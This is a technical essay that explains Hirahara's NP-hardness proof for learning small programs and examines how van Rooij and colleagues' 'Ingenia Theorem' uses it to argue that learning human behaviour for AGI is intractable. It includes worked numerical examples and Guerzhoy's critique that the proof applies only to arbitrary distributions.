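A perfectly predictable bit can be hard to tell from an unpredictable one. The two cases differ in how well the best short program can predict the bit, but the solver doesn't have that program. The samples themselves can look the same in both cases, with random-looking strings followed equally often by 0 and 1. Checking a proposed program takes only 40 fresh samples, because a program that predicts at chance gets all 40 right only about once in a trillion tests. The difficulty is in finding a program to propose. This suggests why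 a search might be necessary, but it doesn't rule out a faster method. It takes a proof to show that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

### Ko's question about learning programs

In 1990 the computer scientist Ker-I Ko asked whether learning efficient programs from examples is NP-hard. In his version of the problem, the solver receives a list of inputs with their correct output bits, a time limit and a size limit, and must decide whether some program within both limits gives the correct output for every input. This problem is in NP, since a computer can check a proposed program by running it.

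Ko found a reason why it would be difficult to prove his problem NP-hard. Most proofs in complexity theory still work if every computer they mention can call the same extra subroutine in a single step, whatever that subroutine computes. Ko showed that no proof with this property can establish that his problem is NP-hard. The question stayed open for three decades, until *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) answered it with a proof without this property. The paper appeared at FOCS, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science.

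### How hidden keys make a bit predictable

Hirahara's reduction starts from formulas that contain "and" and "or" but no "not". Making every letter true always satisfies such a formula, so the interesting question is how few true letters are enough. Earlier researchers had proved that this is NP-hard to answer even roughly. A small formula with people's names as its letters shows how the reduction works:

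(Ana or Ben) and (Ben or Cleo) and (Cleo or Dov).

No single person satisfies all three brackets, but Ben and Cleo together do.

The reduction first uses the formula to divide a secret bit among the four people. It picks three random bits whose sum is even if the secret is 0 and odd if the secret is 1. Ana and Ben receive the first bit, Ben and Cleo the second, and Cleo and Dov the third. Ben and Cleo together hold all three bits, so they can work out the secret. Ana and Dov lack the second bit, so their two bits reveal nothing about the secret. A group can recover the secret exactly when it satisfies the formula. Cryptographers call this a secret sharing scheme, and they call each person's bits a share.

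Next, the reduction hides the shares inside x. It gives each person a long random key that stays the same for all samples. To hide one bit of a share, it draws a fresh random string as long as the key and counts the places where both the string and the key have a 1. If the count is odd, it flips the bit. It then writes the fresh string and the resulting bit into x. Suppose Ben's key is 1011 and the fresh string is 1100. Both have a 1 only in the first place, so the count is odd and a share bit of 1 appears in x as 0. A program that stores Ben's key can repeat the count and undo the flip, but to a program without the key, the bit looks like a coin toss.

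Each sample uses a new secret, new shares and new random strings. The input x contains the hidden shares of all four people, and y is the secret.

If each key is a million bits long, a program that stores Ben's and Cleo's keys needs slightly more than two million bits and always predicts y correctly. A program of one million bits has room for only one key, and one person's key is not enough to recover the secret. The size of the smallest perfect program therefore gives the smallest number of people who can satisfy the formula, and finding that number is the NP-hard problem that the reduction started from.

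In the main technical step of the proof, Hirahara shows that a small program cannot get by with partial information about many keys. A program "knows" a key, in his sense, if a few extra bits are enough to describe the key to someone who already has the program. Random keys are almost impossible to compress. Among strings of a million bits, fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. A program can therefore know only about as many keys as would fit into it. If a program gains a noticeable advantage from a share, one can use the program to write a short description of that share's key, which means that the program knows the key.

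Replacing every share whose key is unknown with coin tosses would therefore barely change the program's success rate. The remaining shares belong to a group too small to recover the secret, so the program is right about half the time. This argument relies only on counting bits of information, not computing steps, so it also covers programs with unlimited running time.

### The theorem and its restatement

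In Hirahara's theorem, the input is a size limit s and a circuit that generates pairs of an n-bit string and a single bit. It is NP-hard, under randomised polynomial-time reductions, to distinguish two cases. In one, some polynomial-time program of size s predicts the bit with probability 1. In the other, no program of size s × g(n), whatever its running time, predicts the bit with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)). Here g(n) = n^(1/(log log n)^c) for some constant c.

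| | Hirahara's theorem | Perfect-vs-Chance |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver receives | a circuit that generates samples | a way of drawing samples |
| Size limit in the perfect case | s | k |
| Size limit in the chance case | s × g(n) | k |
| Running time in the perfect case | polynomial | "efficient" |
| Running time in the chance case | unlimited | unlimited |

The restatement by van Rooij and colleagues differs from Hirahara's original in two ways, and neither invalidates it. Hirahara's version gives the solver a circuit, which it can run to produce samples, so any method that needs only samples also works on that version. Hirahara's version also requires that no program of size s × g(n) beats chance, which implies that no program of size s does. Each of Hirahara's instances is therefore a valid instance of Perfect-vs-Chance with k = s, and a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance would solve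 them all.

The 2024 proof uses the same k in both cases, which gives up some of the original theorem's strength. Hirahara's version shows that the problem stays hard even if the solver may return a program up to g(n) times longer than the shortest perfect one. The practical value of this is hard to judge because the theorem doesn't specify c. For inputs of a million bits, g(n) is about 25 if c is 1 and about 2 if c is 2, with logarithms to base 2. As n increases, g(n) grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

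The circuit in Hirahara's version contains every key, so a solver could read them all. The hardness comes from working out which few are enough, whereas in cryptography it would come from keeping the keys secret.

### How much depends on the size limit

In Hirahara's construction, a perfect program exists even in the chance case. This program stores everyone's key, which works because all the people together can recover the secret, but it is longer than the limit allows.

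A learner can also find a perfect program quickly. In these sources, y depends on whether the sum of certain bits of x is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can find a suitable set of bits from polynomially many samples. Hirahara points out that it is easy here to find a rule that fits, but NP-hard to decide whether such a rule can be compressed into a small program.

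The uncompressed rule needs one bit for each bit of x, to record whether that bit belongs to the sum, plus a short instruction for using this record. In the example with four people, x hides six share bits, each with its own string of a million bits, so the rule takes about six million bits, while the smallest perfect program takes about two million. If the size limit were seven million bits, Gaussian elimination would solve the learning problem. In general, sources of this kind are hard only when the size limit is below roughly n bits, the length of a single input.

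Dr. Ingenia's circumstances look quite different, because with page-long situations and a neural network of 50 million parameters, K is 100,000 times as large as n. More memory is supposed to leave her with the same problem and a larger limit K′, but for a source built from Hirahara's keys, the problem becomes much easier once K′ slightly exceeds n. The theorem still holds, because AI-by-Learning requires a method that works for every permitted combination of K and D, including those with a tight limit. But these hard cases provide no evidence that learning stays hard when memory is plentiful.

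There are other reasons to expect that some sources stay hard. When Leslie Valiant founded the modern theory of learning in 1984, he noted that cryptographic assumptions make some learning problems intractable even if the learner may return any program that runs fast. Those assumptions are stronger than the one behind the Ingenia Theorem. Nobody has derived the same conclusion from NP-hardness alone for ordinary programs and circuits, though complexity theorists have done so for some special models of computation, such as circuits with access to a long random string supplied with the problem. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that a large class of reductions cannot prove such a result in the standard setting, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is wrong.

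Hirahara's paper gives an idea of how large the missing step is. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what is known about complexity. In one of them, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Whether we live in Heuristica is one of the major open questions in the field. The theorem would rule Heuristica out if Hirahara's factor g(n) could be raised to 1.01 × n. For inputs of 16,000 bits, this means showing that the problem stays NP-hard when the chance case excludes even programs 16,160 times longer than s.

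Heuristica also shows why the size limit can't simply be dropped. Hirahara cites his earlier proof with Mikito Nanashima that, if NP were easy on average, it would be feasible to learn from every distribution that a polynomial-size circuit can sample, provided the learner may return a longer program than the one it is trying to match. In Heuristica, the Ingenia Theorem could therefore be true while a learner with enough memory succeeded on every such source with one correct output bit per input. Few researchers think we live in Heuristica, since modern encryption would be insecure there, but ruling it out requires a stronger assumption than the worst-case hardness of NP.

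### The assumption that NP is not contained in BPP

Hirahara's reduction draws its keys at random, and these are occasionally easy to compress. If a few true letters satisfy the formula, the small perfect program exists whatever the keys are, so compressibility does not affect the result. If the formula needs many true letters, compressible keys might allow a small program to succeed when none should. For a formula with 100 letters, the probability that the keys fail Hirahara's test for randomness is below one in 10³⁰.

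Because of this element of chance, "NP-hard" has a slightly weaker meaning here than in the map-colouring example. A fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance would yield fast randomised algorithms for all problems in NP, but not necessarily fast deterministic ones. So no efficient algorithm, randomised or deterministic, solves Perfect-vs-Chance unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve.

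Hardly anyone expects that. It would mean that an algorithm that tosses coins could quickly solve every instance of satisfiability, and all public-key encryption would be breakable, since checking whether a private key matches a public one is easy. Many theorists also suspect that P and BPP are the same class, meaning that any decision problem an algorithm can solve quickly with coin tosses can also be solved quickly without them. If they are right, the assumption is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

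The assumption only rules out polynomial running times. It would still allow an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. To get a stronger lower bound, theorists often assume the exponential time hypothesis, which states that satisfiability with three literals per clause and v variables takes at least 2^(av) steps in the worst case, for some constant a > 0. This hypothesis implies P ≠ NP but is a much stronger claim.

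Even the randomised exponential time hypothesis doesn't immediately give a lower bound of 2ⁿ for Perfect-vs-Chance, because Hirahara's reduction turns short formulas into very long inputs. With 100 letters, ten bits per share and γ = 1/2, his proof uses keys of at least 16 trillion bits. If a formula with v letters becomes an input of length n, where n is about v^r bits, then a lower bound that is exponential in v is exponential only in the r-th root of n. Hirahara chose these lengths to make the proof work, and a reduction that produces shorter inputs might give a better bound.

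### Neighbouring results on small programs and circuits

In 2020, Rahul Ilango studied a close relative of Ko's problem, in which the solver receives a table listing a function's output for only some inputs and must decide whether a circuit of a given size matches the entries. Ilango proved that this takes more than polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis is true. Hirahara proved in the same 2022 paper that the problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions, which removes the need for the stronger hypothesis. *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard* (2025), by Ludmila Glinskih and Artur Riazanov, again relies on the exponential time hypothesis to prove a similar result for branching programs, which read one input bit at a time and branch on its value.

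The version with a complete table, known as the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, has gone much longer without a proof that it is NP-hard. Leonid Levin is said to have delayed his founding 1973 paper on NP-completeness because he hoped to prove in it that this problem is NP-complete. Hirahara and Ilango gave a proof for an approximate version in 2025, but it relies on further unproven assumptions. Halley Goldberg and Valentine Kabanets (2024) studied what would follow if randomised reductions could show that it is NP-hard to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and noted that very little was known about this.

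All of these are worst-case results. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, is about average-case hardness in agnostic learning, where no program has to predict perfectly and the learner tries to come close to the best one available. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard, on average, to approximate the size of the smallest suitable program to within a certain factor. The factor depends on how much extra information it takes to sample from the source. Here "on average" refers to instances that some efficient procedure generates at random, so even this result does not show how hard it is to learn from one particular source, such as a record of human behaviour.

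## Following the reduction step by step

Van Rooij and colleagues prove the Ingenia Theorem by supposing that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning exists and turning it into a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's theorem rules out such a solver unless NP is contained in BPP. They sketch this argument in the main text and leave the probability calculation to an appendix. The reconstruction below follows their sketch and fills the gaps with standard calculations, so its constants and some of its details may differ from those in the appendix.

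The proof relies on the fact that a learner can find a good short program only if one exists. Somebody who doesn't know whether a source is perfect or chance can therefore run the learner on it and test the programs it returns. If one of them clearly beats chance, the source cannot be a chance source. If none does after many attempts, the source is very probably not a perfect one, because the learner would have found a program that does.

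### From a learner to a solver

The solver receives a number k and a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It then works in four steps.

1. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K = k. The only possible behaviours are 0 and 1.
2. Run the learner many times, each time with new samples and new coin tosses. Stop any run that exceeds the learner's time limit, and discard any program longer than k bits.
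3. Test each remaining program on new samples, and record how often its output equals y.
4. Take the highest of these test scores. Answer "perfect" if it reaches a threshold halfway between 1/2 and 1/2 + ε(n), and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y. Each x that occurs therefore comes with only one value of y, so B_s has one member and the chance level is 1/2. This is a valid instance of AI-by-Learning, and a good program exists within the size limit, so each run of the learner has a probability of at least δ(n) of returning a program whose true score is at least 1/2 + ε(n). With enough runs, at least one almost certainly returns such a program, and with enough test samples, that program almost certainly passes the threshold.

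In the chance case, no program meets the learner's target, so the learner may return anything. This doesn't matter because no program of at most k bits has a true score above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)). Every program that survives step 2 is therefore at best slightly better than chance, and a long enough test will show this.

The formal definition of AI-by-Learning has to be read with the added condition that a good program exists within the limit K. The proof still holds with this condition, because the solver relies on the learner only in the perfect case. It also holds under a more generous condition, which requires the learner to succeed only if some program within the limit is flawless.

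### How far a test score can mislead

A program's test score is the share of N fresh samples on which its output equals y. Luck can push this above or below the true score p, which is the probability of a correct output on a fresh sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of luck: the probability that the test score exceeds p by t or more is at most

e^(−2t²N),

and the same bound holds for falling short of p by t or more.

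Let X be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and choose a positive number λ. The test score exceeds p by at least t exactly when the differences X − p add up to at least tN, or equivalently, when e raised to λ times this sum is at least e^(λtN). The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a level L is at most its average divided by L. Because the samples are independent, the average of the exponential is the product of N averages, one for each sample, and a short calculation shows that each is at most e^(λ²/8). The probability that the score exceeds p by at least t is therefore at most e^(Nλ²/8 − λtN). Choosing λ = 4t minimizes this bound and gives e^(−2t²N).

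The number of samples is in the exponent, so taking more samples quickly makes errors very rare. The deviation t is squared, so detecting a margin ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many samples.

### The solver at work on strings of 100 bits

Let n = 100, δ = ε = 0.01 and γ = 1/2. In the chance case, no program of at most k bits has a true score above 1/2 + 1/2¹⁰, which is about 0.50098. In the perfect case, each run of the learner has at least a 1 per cent chance of returning a program with a true score of 0.51 or more. The threshold is 0.505. The solver runs the learner 500 times and tests each program on 350,000 fresh samples.

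Suppose the source is perfect. The probability that all 500 runs fail is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66 per cent. Even if at least one run succeeds, the solver can still go wrong when the good program scores below 0.505 in its test. That score would be at least 0.005 below the program's true score, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of this is at most e^(−17.5), or about 1 in 40 million.

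If the source is a chance source, a program of at most k bits would have to exceed its true score by at least 0.00402 to reach the threshold. The probability of this is at most e^(−11.33), or about 0.0012 per cent. The solver tests 500 programs, so the probability that at least one reaches the threshold is at most 500 times as large, or about 0.60 per cent.

| What can go wrong | Perfect source | Chance source |
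|---|---|---|
| No run returns a good program | at most 0.66% | does not matter |
| A test score lands on the wrong side of 0.505 | at most 0.0000025% | at most 0.60% for all 500 programs together |
| Wrong answer | less than 1% | less than 1% |

BPP allows an error of one third, so this is far better than the proof needs.

The tests have to be long because the solver picks the highest of 500 scores, which is usually inflated by chance. With only 10,000 samples per test, the top score among 500 programs with a true score of 0.50098 would typically be about 0.516, and the solver would classify most chance sources as perfect. With 350,000 samples, the top score is typically about 0.5035, which is safely below the threshold.

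The tests use 500 × 350,000 = 175 million samples in total. A solver could use fewer by collecting all 500 programs first and testing them on a single batch of 350,000. This works because the calculation adds up the error probabilities of the individual programs, and the sum is a valid upper limit whether or not the tests are independent. Each program only has to be tested on samples that were not used to produce it.

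The numbers of runs and samples grow polynomially with n. If n is 1,000 and δ and ε are 1/n, the same calculation gives 5,000 runs and about 28 million samples per test, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ samples in total if each test draws its own. That total is about 800 times as large as for strings a tenth as long. If δ and ε are 1/nᵈ, the number of runs grows like nᵈ and the number of samples per test like n²ᵈ × log n. The learner takes polynomially many steps per run, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time.

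The argument works for very small margins only once n is large enough. With ε = 1/n² and n = 100, the learner has to beat chance by only 0.0001, but programs in the chance case may beat it by up to 0.00098. A useless program could then meet the learner's target, so no test could separate the two cases. When γ is 1/2, the bound in the chance case is below 1/n² for every n above 256. Hirahara's bound has to be negligible so that every non-negligible margin exceeds it once n is large enough. If the bound were 1/n³, the proof could not cover learners with a margin of 1/n⁴.

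### Testing a program when each sample shows one behaviour

In the sketch, the solver counts the situations in which a program returns a behaviour in B_s. A sample shows only one member of B_s, so samples alone are generally not enough to compute this count.

Comparing the program's output with y avoids the problem. In the perfect case, y is the only member of B_s, so the comparison gives the count the sketch requires. In the chance case, the promise limits the probability that a program's output equals y, which is the probability the comparison measures.

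The difference between the two tests matters when both answers occur for the same situation. Perfect-vs-Chance allows a source in which y is a fair coin toss unrelated to x. Both 0 and 1 then belong to B_s for every x, so every program would score 100 per cent on a literal membership test. The solver would wrongly answer "perfect", even though y cannot be predicted from x. If the solver compares outputs with y instead, it answers correctly, because every program scores about 50 per cent.

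AI-by-Learning does not allow such a source, because it requires at least one behaviour to be wrong in every situation. The learner may therefore behave erratically when the solver gives it such samples. It might never stop, for example, so step 2 includes a time limit. The conflict does not arise in Hirahara's instances, where x contains everybody's hidden shares and the keys never change, so x determines y even when no short program can compute y from x.

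The reduction also works with more than two behaviours. If the learner requires behaviours of m bits, the solver can attach m − 1 random bits to each y and look only at the first bit of each program's output. Half of all behaviours are then acceptable in every situation, so the chance level is still 1/2. Extracting the first bit makes a program slightly longer, but Hirahara's original theorem allows for this because its chance case also excludes somewhat longer programs.

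Finally, the solver has to run the programs it tests, so step 3 requires them to run in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues allow every program in the specification language to run in polynomial time but do not require it. If a learner could return programs that take 2ⁿ steps, the solver could spend exponential time on its first test, and stopping the program early might discard the only good one. Hirahara also requires polynomial running time when he derives the hardness of learning from his own theorem.

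### When programs have to be circuits or finite-state machines

Setting K = k assumes that both problems measure program length in the same language. Hirahara counts the bits of programs for a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm. Dr. Ingenia may prefer a different programming language or restrict herself to circuits, neural networks or finite-state machines.

Using another general-purpose language changes little. Any program can be rewritten in it by including an interpreter, which adds a fixed number of bits, c. The solver sets K = k + c so that the perfect program still fits. Translating the learner's program back may add another c bits, so it may have up to k + 2c bits by Hirahara's measure. Perfect-vs-Chance, as van Rooij and colleagues state it, excludes only programs of up to k bits in the chance case. Hirahara's original theorem excludes programs up to g(n) times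 as long, which covers the extra bits once n is large.

With circuits, the overhead of translation is no longer fixed. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov, a program recovers the secret from three hidden share bits, two of Ben's and one of Cleo's. It stores Ben's and Cleo's million-bit keys once each and applies Ben's twice. A circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for each use. Its output depends on about half the bits in each of three fresh strings, or 1.5 million bits of x in total. A circuit made of two-input gates needs about as many gates as it has relevant inputs. A plain list that names both inputs of each gate, at 23 bits per name, therefore takes about 69 million bits.

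If the solver sets K to slightly more than two million, no perfect circuit in this format fits. The learner is then not required to find anything, so the argument for the perfect case fails. A plain feedforward network, which also lacks loops, has the same problem.

The solver could raise K to fit the circuit, but only if the chance case still rules out circuits of the new length. Naming the inputs multiplies the length by a factor that grows like log n, which g(n) eventually exceeds. Using keys repeatedly may add more length, because the same person can appear in many brackets of a long formula, and each appearance that the circuit uses makes it longer.

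Finite-state machines raise a different difficulty. Such a machine reads x one bit at a time and must track both its position and the running sum. The obvious machine for the four-person example has about 12 million states, two for each of the six million positions in x. A machine with that many states can add up any selection of the bits in x, so it can use everybody's keys as easily as two people's. If K is large enough to allow this machine, a perfect predictor also exists in the chance case, and the learner might return it. If K is smaller, a suitable machine may not exist in the perfect case.

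These difficulties mean that a proof for circuits or finite-state machines needs more than the step K = k, not that AI-by-Learning is easy for those languages. A second theorem in Hirahara's paper would help with circuits. For some constant a > 0, it is NP-hard to tell whether some circuit of size s/log s predicts y perfectly, or whether even circuits nᵃ times as large succeed with probability at most 1/2 + 1/nᵃ.

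A reduction from this second theorem would prove less in one respect, because it would cover only learners that beat chance by more than 1/nᵃ. Because s grows exponentially with n in that theorem, the learner's time would also have to be measured against K, not only against the length of a situation. Hirahara also mentions that learning circuits of size s with circuits of size s is NP-hard, a result known to specialists but without a clear original source. That result could replace the step K = k only if it also held for learners that barely beat chance.

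### What the size limit does in the proof

In the chance case, the promise covers only programs of at most k bits. Longer programs may predict y perfectly, and in Hirahara's sources they do. The proof therefore depends on requiring the learner to stay within the limit.

The four-person source is a chance source if k is one million bits, but a perfect source if k is 2.1 million bits, because Ben's and Cleo's keys then fit. The samples are identical in both cases, but the solver has to output "chance" in the first and "perfect" in the second.

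Now suppose the learner may return programs of up to seven million bits. It can use Gaussian elimination to find the rule, about six million bits long, that adds up the right bits of x. This rule gets a test score of 1 whatever k is. If the solver accepts the rule, it always answers "perfect", which is wrong for the smaller k. If the solver discards the rule for being too long, it always answers "chance", which is wrong for the larger k. The learner solves the prediction problem completely but does not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence does not contradict the hardness proof.

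The proof still holds if the learner may slightly exceed the size limit. Hirahara's chance case excludes programs up to g(n) times the size of the perfect one, so the solver can accept, for example, a program twice as long as the limit once g(n) exceeds 2. The contradiction disappears when the learner may exceed the limit by more than a factor of g(n).

### Hardness without a size limit

To defeat a learner that may return an efficient program of any length, a source must contain a secret that extra length cannot replace. Cryptographers have candidates for this, such as pseudorandom functions. Each is a fast rule with a short random key, and no efficient procedure without the key can tell its outputs from coin tosses. Suppose a source draws x at random and sets y to one output bit of such a function. A short program that contains the key predicts y perfectly. If a learner could find any efficient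 program, however long, that beats chance by a non-negligible margin, it would break the function, because testing that program on fresh samples would distinguish y from a coin toss, which no program can predict.

This argument needs a stronger assumption than NP-hardness provides. Encryption is useful only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to break. The assumption that NP is not contained in BPP guarantees only that each fast algorithm fails on some instances, which might be so rare that nobody could produce them deliberately. Hirahara describes a line of work, begun by Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, that replaces cryptography with specific assumptions that certain problems in NP are hard on average. These assumptions are also stronger than worst-case hardness.

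Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that a proof from NP-hardness alone would rule out Pessiland, another of Impagliazzo's five possible worlds. In Pessiland, NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, do not exist. Most of cryptography depends on such functions. Researchers have tried for decades to show that average-case hardness in NP is enough to build them, and ruling out Pessiland would prove it.

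Recent work on related problems still relies on additional assumptions. Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, prove that several problems about the complexity of programs and circuits are NP-hard under two assumptions. The first is that a highly secure form of indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such obfuscation scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same length compute the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. The second assumption is that no system for proving logical formulas is close to the best possible.

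### The statement that the reduction proves

The step from Perfect-vs-Chance to learning is standard. Hirahara had already noted that a fast learner would solve his decision problem, and concluded that learning efficient programs of size s is NP-hard even if the learner may return efficient programs up to g(n) times as long. His conclusion concerns highly accurate learners. His bound for the chance case lets Van Rooij and colleagues extend it to learners that succeed rarely and barely beat chance, and they express the result in terms of situations and behaviours.

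In step 1, the solver gives the learner samples made of hidden keys and shares, not data recorded from people. The guarantee must still cover these samples, because otherwise the learner's failures would give the solver no information. According to Guerzhoy, the appendix therefore assumes a learner that works "regardless of the distribution". He accepts that the proof can work under this definition but disputes that the definition captures learning from human behaviour.

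For programs in a general-purpose language, the reduction then establishes the following.

*Assume that NP is not contained in BPP. Take any general-purpose language whose programs run in polynomial time, and any non-negligible functions δ and ε, with ε(n) at most 1/2. Then no randomised algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n and K can do the following* for every samplable distribution D *and every limit K for which some program of at most K bits always picks an acceptable behaviour: return, with probability at least δ(n), a program of at most K bits that satisfies Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).*

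The phrase "for every samplable distribution" is part of the requirement on the algorithm. The theorem rules out a fast algorithm that succeeds on all these distributions, so each fast algorithm fails on at least one distribution, with a limit K. Different algorithms may fail on different distributions. The theorem does not identify a single distribution on which they all fail, and it does not state that learning is hard for any distribution chosen in advance.

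## Checking whether the theorem applies to human behaviour

The Ingenia Theorem rules out a fast learner that works on every samplable distribution, but van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion about AGI requires a claim about one specific distribution, that of human behaviour.

- What the proof establishes: no efficient learner succeeds on every samplable distribution.
- What the conclusion requires: no efficient learner succeeds on the distribution of human behaviour.

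Even if no learner can handle every samplable distribution, it doesn't follow that no learner can handle human behaviour. Nobody can speak every language, but many people can speak Dutch. The converse does hold if human behaviour is samplable, because a learner that handles every samplable distribution would then also handle human behaviour. The claim about human behaviour is therefore the stronger of the two and needs its own proof.

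### Two meanings of D

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the 12 November 2024 version of his critique, Guerzhoy (2024) traces the gap to the use of D for two distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour from which Dr. Ingenia draws her samples. In the proof, they also use D for the distribution in an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give that instance's samples to the learner.

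Suppose a learner works very well on human behaviour but on nothing else. Given samples made of hidden keys and shares, it may return useless programs even when a perfect one exists. The solver then answers "chance" for both perfect and chance sources. Such a learner doesn't help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict the theorem.

Guerzhoy concludes that the proof can work if D is arbitrary, but that "AI-by-Learning" is then a misleading name for the general problem of learning a function from examples. Researchers have known since Valiant's work of 1984 that some functions are unlearnable. Guerzhoy also concludes that the name fits if D is the distribution of human behaviour, but that nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to this version of the problem.

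He is a little unfair to the first option. Valiant's observation relied on cryptographic assumptions, whereas the Ingenia Theorem needs only the weaker assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, though it also requires a strict size limit. In his 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments about language models, Guerzhoy restates the result as a proof that such systems cannot learn some samplable functions. This is too narrow, since the theorem covers every fast learning method. It is also slightly too strong, because the proof shows that each fast learner fails on some function but does not provide a single function that they all fail to learn.

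The taxonomy lists the authors' argument among claims that a skill is "unlearnable from feasible amounts of data". This description doesn't fit the theorem well, because a moderate number of samples is enough to identify a good program when one of limited length predicts perfectly. The theorem concerns the computation needed to find that program.

Guerzhoy's taxonomy lists the critique as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original article. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. There are few other assessments. In November 2024, Manfred Thaller wrote in *AI and ML*, a post to the digital humanities mailing list Humanist Discussion Group, that he could find no fault in the proof, but added that he did not feel comfortable with complexity theory. His verdict is compatible with Guerzhoy's, because the problem lies in how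 the result is used, and a reader who checks only whether each step of the reduction follows from the last will not find it.

### Photographs and brightness

Guerzhoy supports his objection by replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout the proof, which leaves its mathematical structure unchanged. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the same network as an example of how large AI models can be.

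The best-known version of the task has 1,000 categories, so random guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time. Always giving the same answer does no better, because the categories are about equally common in the test pictures. The 2012 network chose the right category for more than 60 per cent of the pictures.

ImageNet is also closer to human behaviour than its use as a substitute suggests, because people judged which label belongs to which photograph. Each photograph is a situation, each label is a behaviour, and the pairs are a small part of what humans do. A practical learner exceeds the theorem's threshold by a wide margin on this distribution of human behaviour.

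The formal definition does not mention breadth, so it does not exclude ImageNet for covering only the labelling of photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues could object that this task is too narrow. They apply their argument to what they call substantive capacities, such as language, reasoning and perception, which operate on an unlimited range of situations rather than within a fixed problem space. But that objection would also exclude the sources that make AI-by-Learning hard, which involve a single kind of task with only two behaviours, 0 and 1.

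Another possible answer is that ImageNet's pictures have a fixed size, while intractability concerns growing inputs. Sorting pictures into bright and dark is an example without this limitation. A picture can have any number of pixels, and it is bright if the sum of their values exceeds some unknown threshold. A learner can add up the pixel values of each sample picture and set its own threshold halfway between the highest sum among the dark pictures and the lowest sum among the bright ones.

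This learner can be wrong about a new picture only if its brightness falls between that of the brightest dark picture and that of the darkest bright picture in the 999 samples. The new picture would then be either the brightest dark picture or the darkest bright one among all 1,000. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a mistake is at most 2 in 1,000. This bound holds for pictures of any size, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

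Replacing "AGI" with this task would nevertheless turn the Ingenia Theorem into a proof that sorting by brightness is intractable. Guerzhoy takes the ImageNet example to show that the proof is incorrect. More exactly, both examples show that the theorem does not imply that a particular source is hard. The brightness learner fails badly on hidden keys, so it is compatible with the theorem.

### Easy families inside hard problems

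Similarly, satisfiability is NP-hard in general, but 2-SAT, the version with two entries in each bracket, is tractable. We may therefore learn nothing from a problem's worst case about the instances we care about. Learning human behaviour might likewise be a tractable special case of learning samplable distributions.

Human behaviour might also be like 3-SAT, a restricted family of formulas with three entries in every bracket, which is as hard as satisfiability in general. So human behaviour isn't necessarily easy to learn just because it is special, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. Finding out whether a restricted family is hard requires studying that family. Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not proved the opposite of the paper's conclusion, and he agrees with its authors that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

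Elsewhere in their article, Van Rooij and colleagues give similar advice to cognitive scientists, who often describe a mental capacity as a formal problem and then discover that the problem is intractable. They recommend looking for a minimal revision that makes the problem tractable and preserves the ideas behind the theory. Narrowing the range of inputs is a common revision. AI-by-Learning is a formal description of what engineers attempt, and one could respond to its intractability the same way, by asking whether it remains intractable when D is limited to sources that resemble people.

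### Whether the idealisations give a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues hold that the real engineering task must be at least as hard as the formal problem, because Dr. Ingenia, the engineer in the formal problem, works under ideal conditions and has to meet only a very low standard. They call the complexity of her problem "a gross underestimation" of the complexity of the real one.

These concessions do not establish a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because the model's task is harder in at least one other way. Dr. Ingenia's method must work on every samplable source, while a real engineer's method has to work only on people.

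Looking up a word shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose the real task is to find a word in an alphabetical dictionary with a million entries, printed so badly that you have to read each entry ten times to be sure of it. If you open the book in the middle and keep halving the remaining range, you need to check about 20 entries, which takes 200 readings. Now suppose a theorist idealises the task by making the print perfect, but also allows the entries to be in any order. Each entry then takes only one reading, but you have to check about 500,000 on average, so the idealised task takes 2,500 times as much work as the real one, despite the better print.

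A valid lower bound requires a reduction that solves AI-by-Learning using a method that learns from human data. The paper's idealisations do not supply such a reduction. They would support the claim if the formal problem kept the structure of human behaviour and removed only the noise, the bias and the high standards.

### One source is one instance

Even if somebody wrote down the exact distribution of human behaviour and used it in place of the arbitrary D, the resulting problem could not be intractable. A fixed distribution with a fixed limit K is one instance of AI-by-Learning, and there is a fast method for any single instance.

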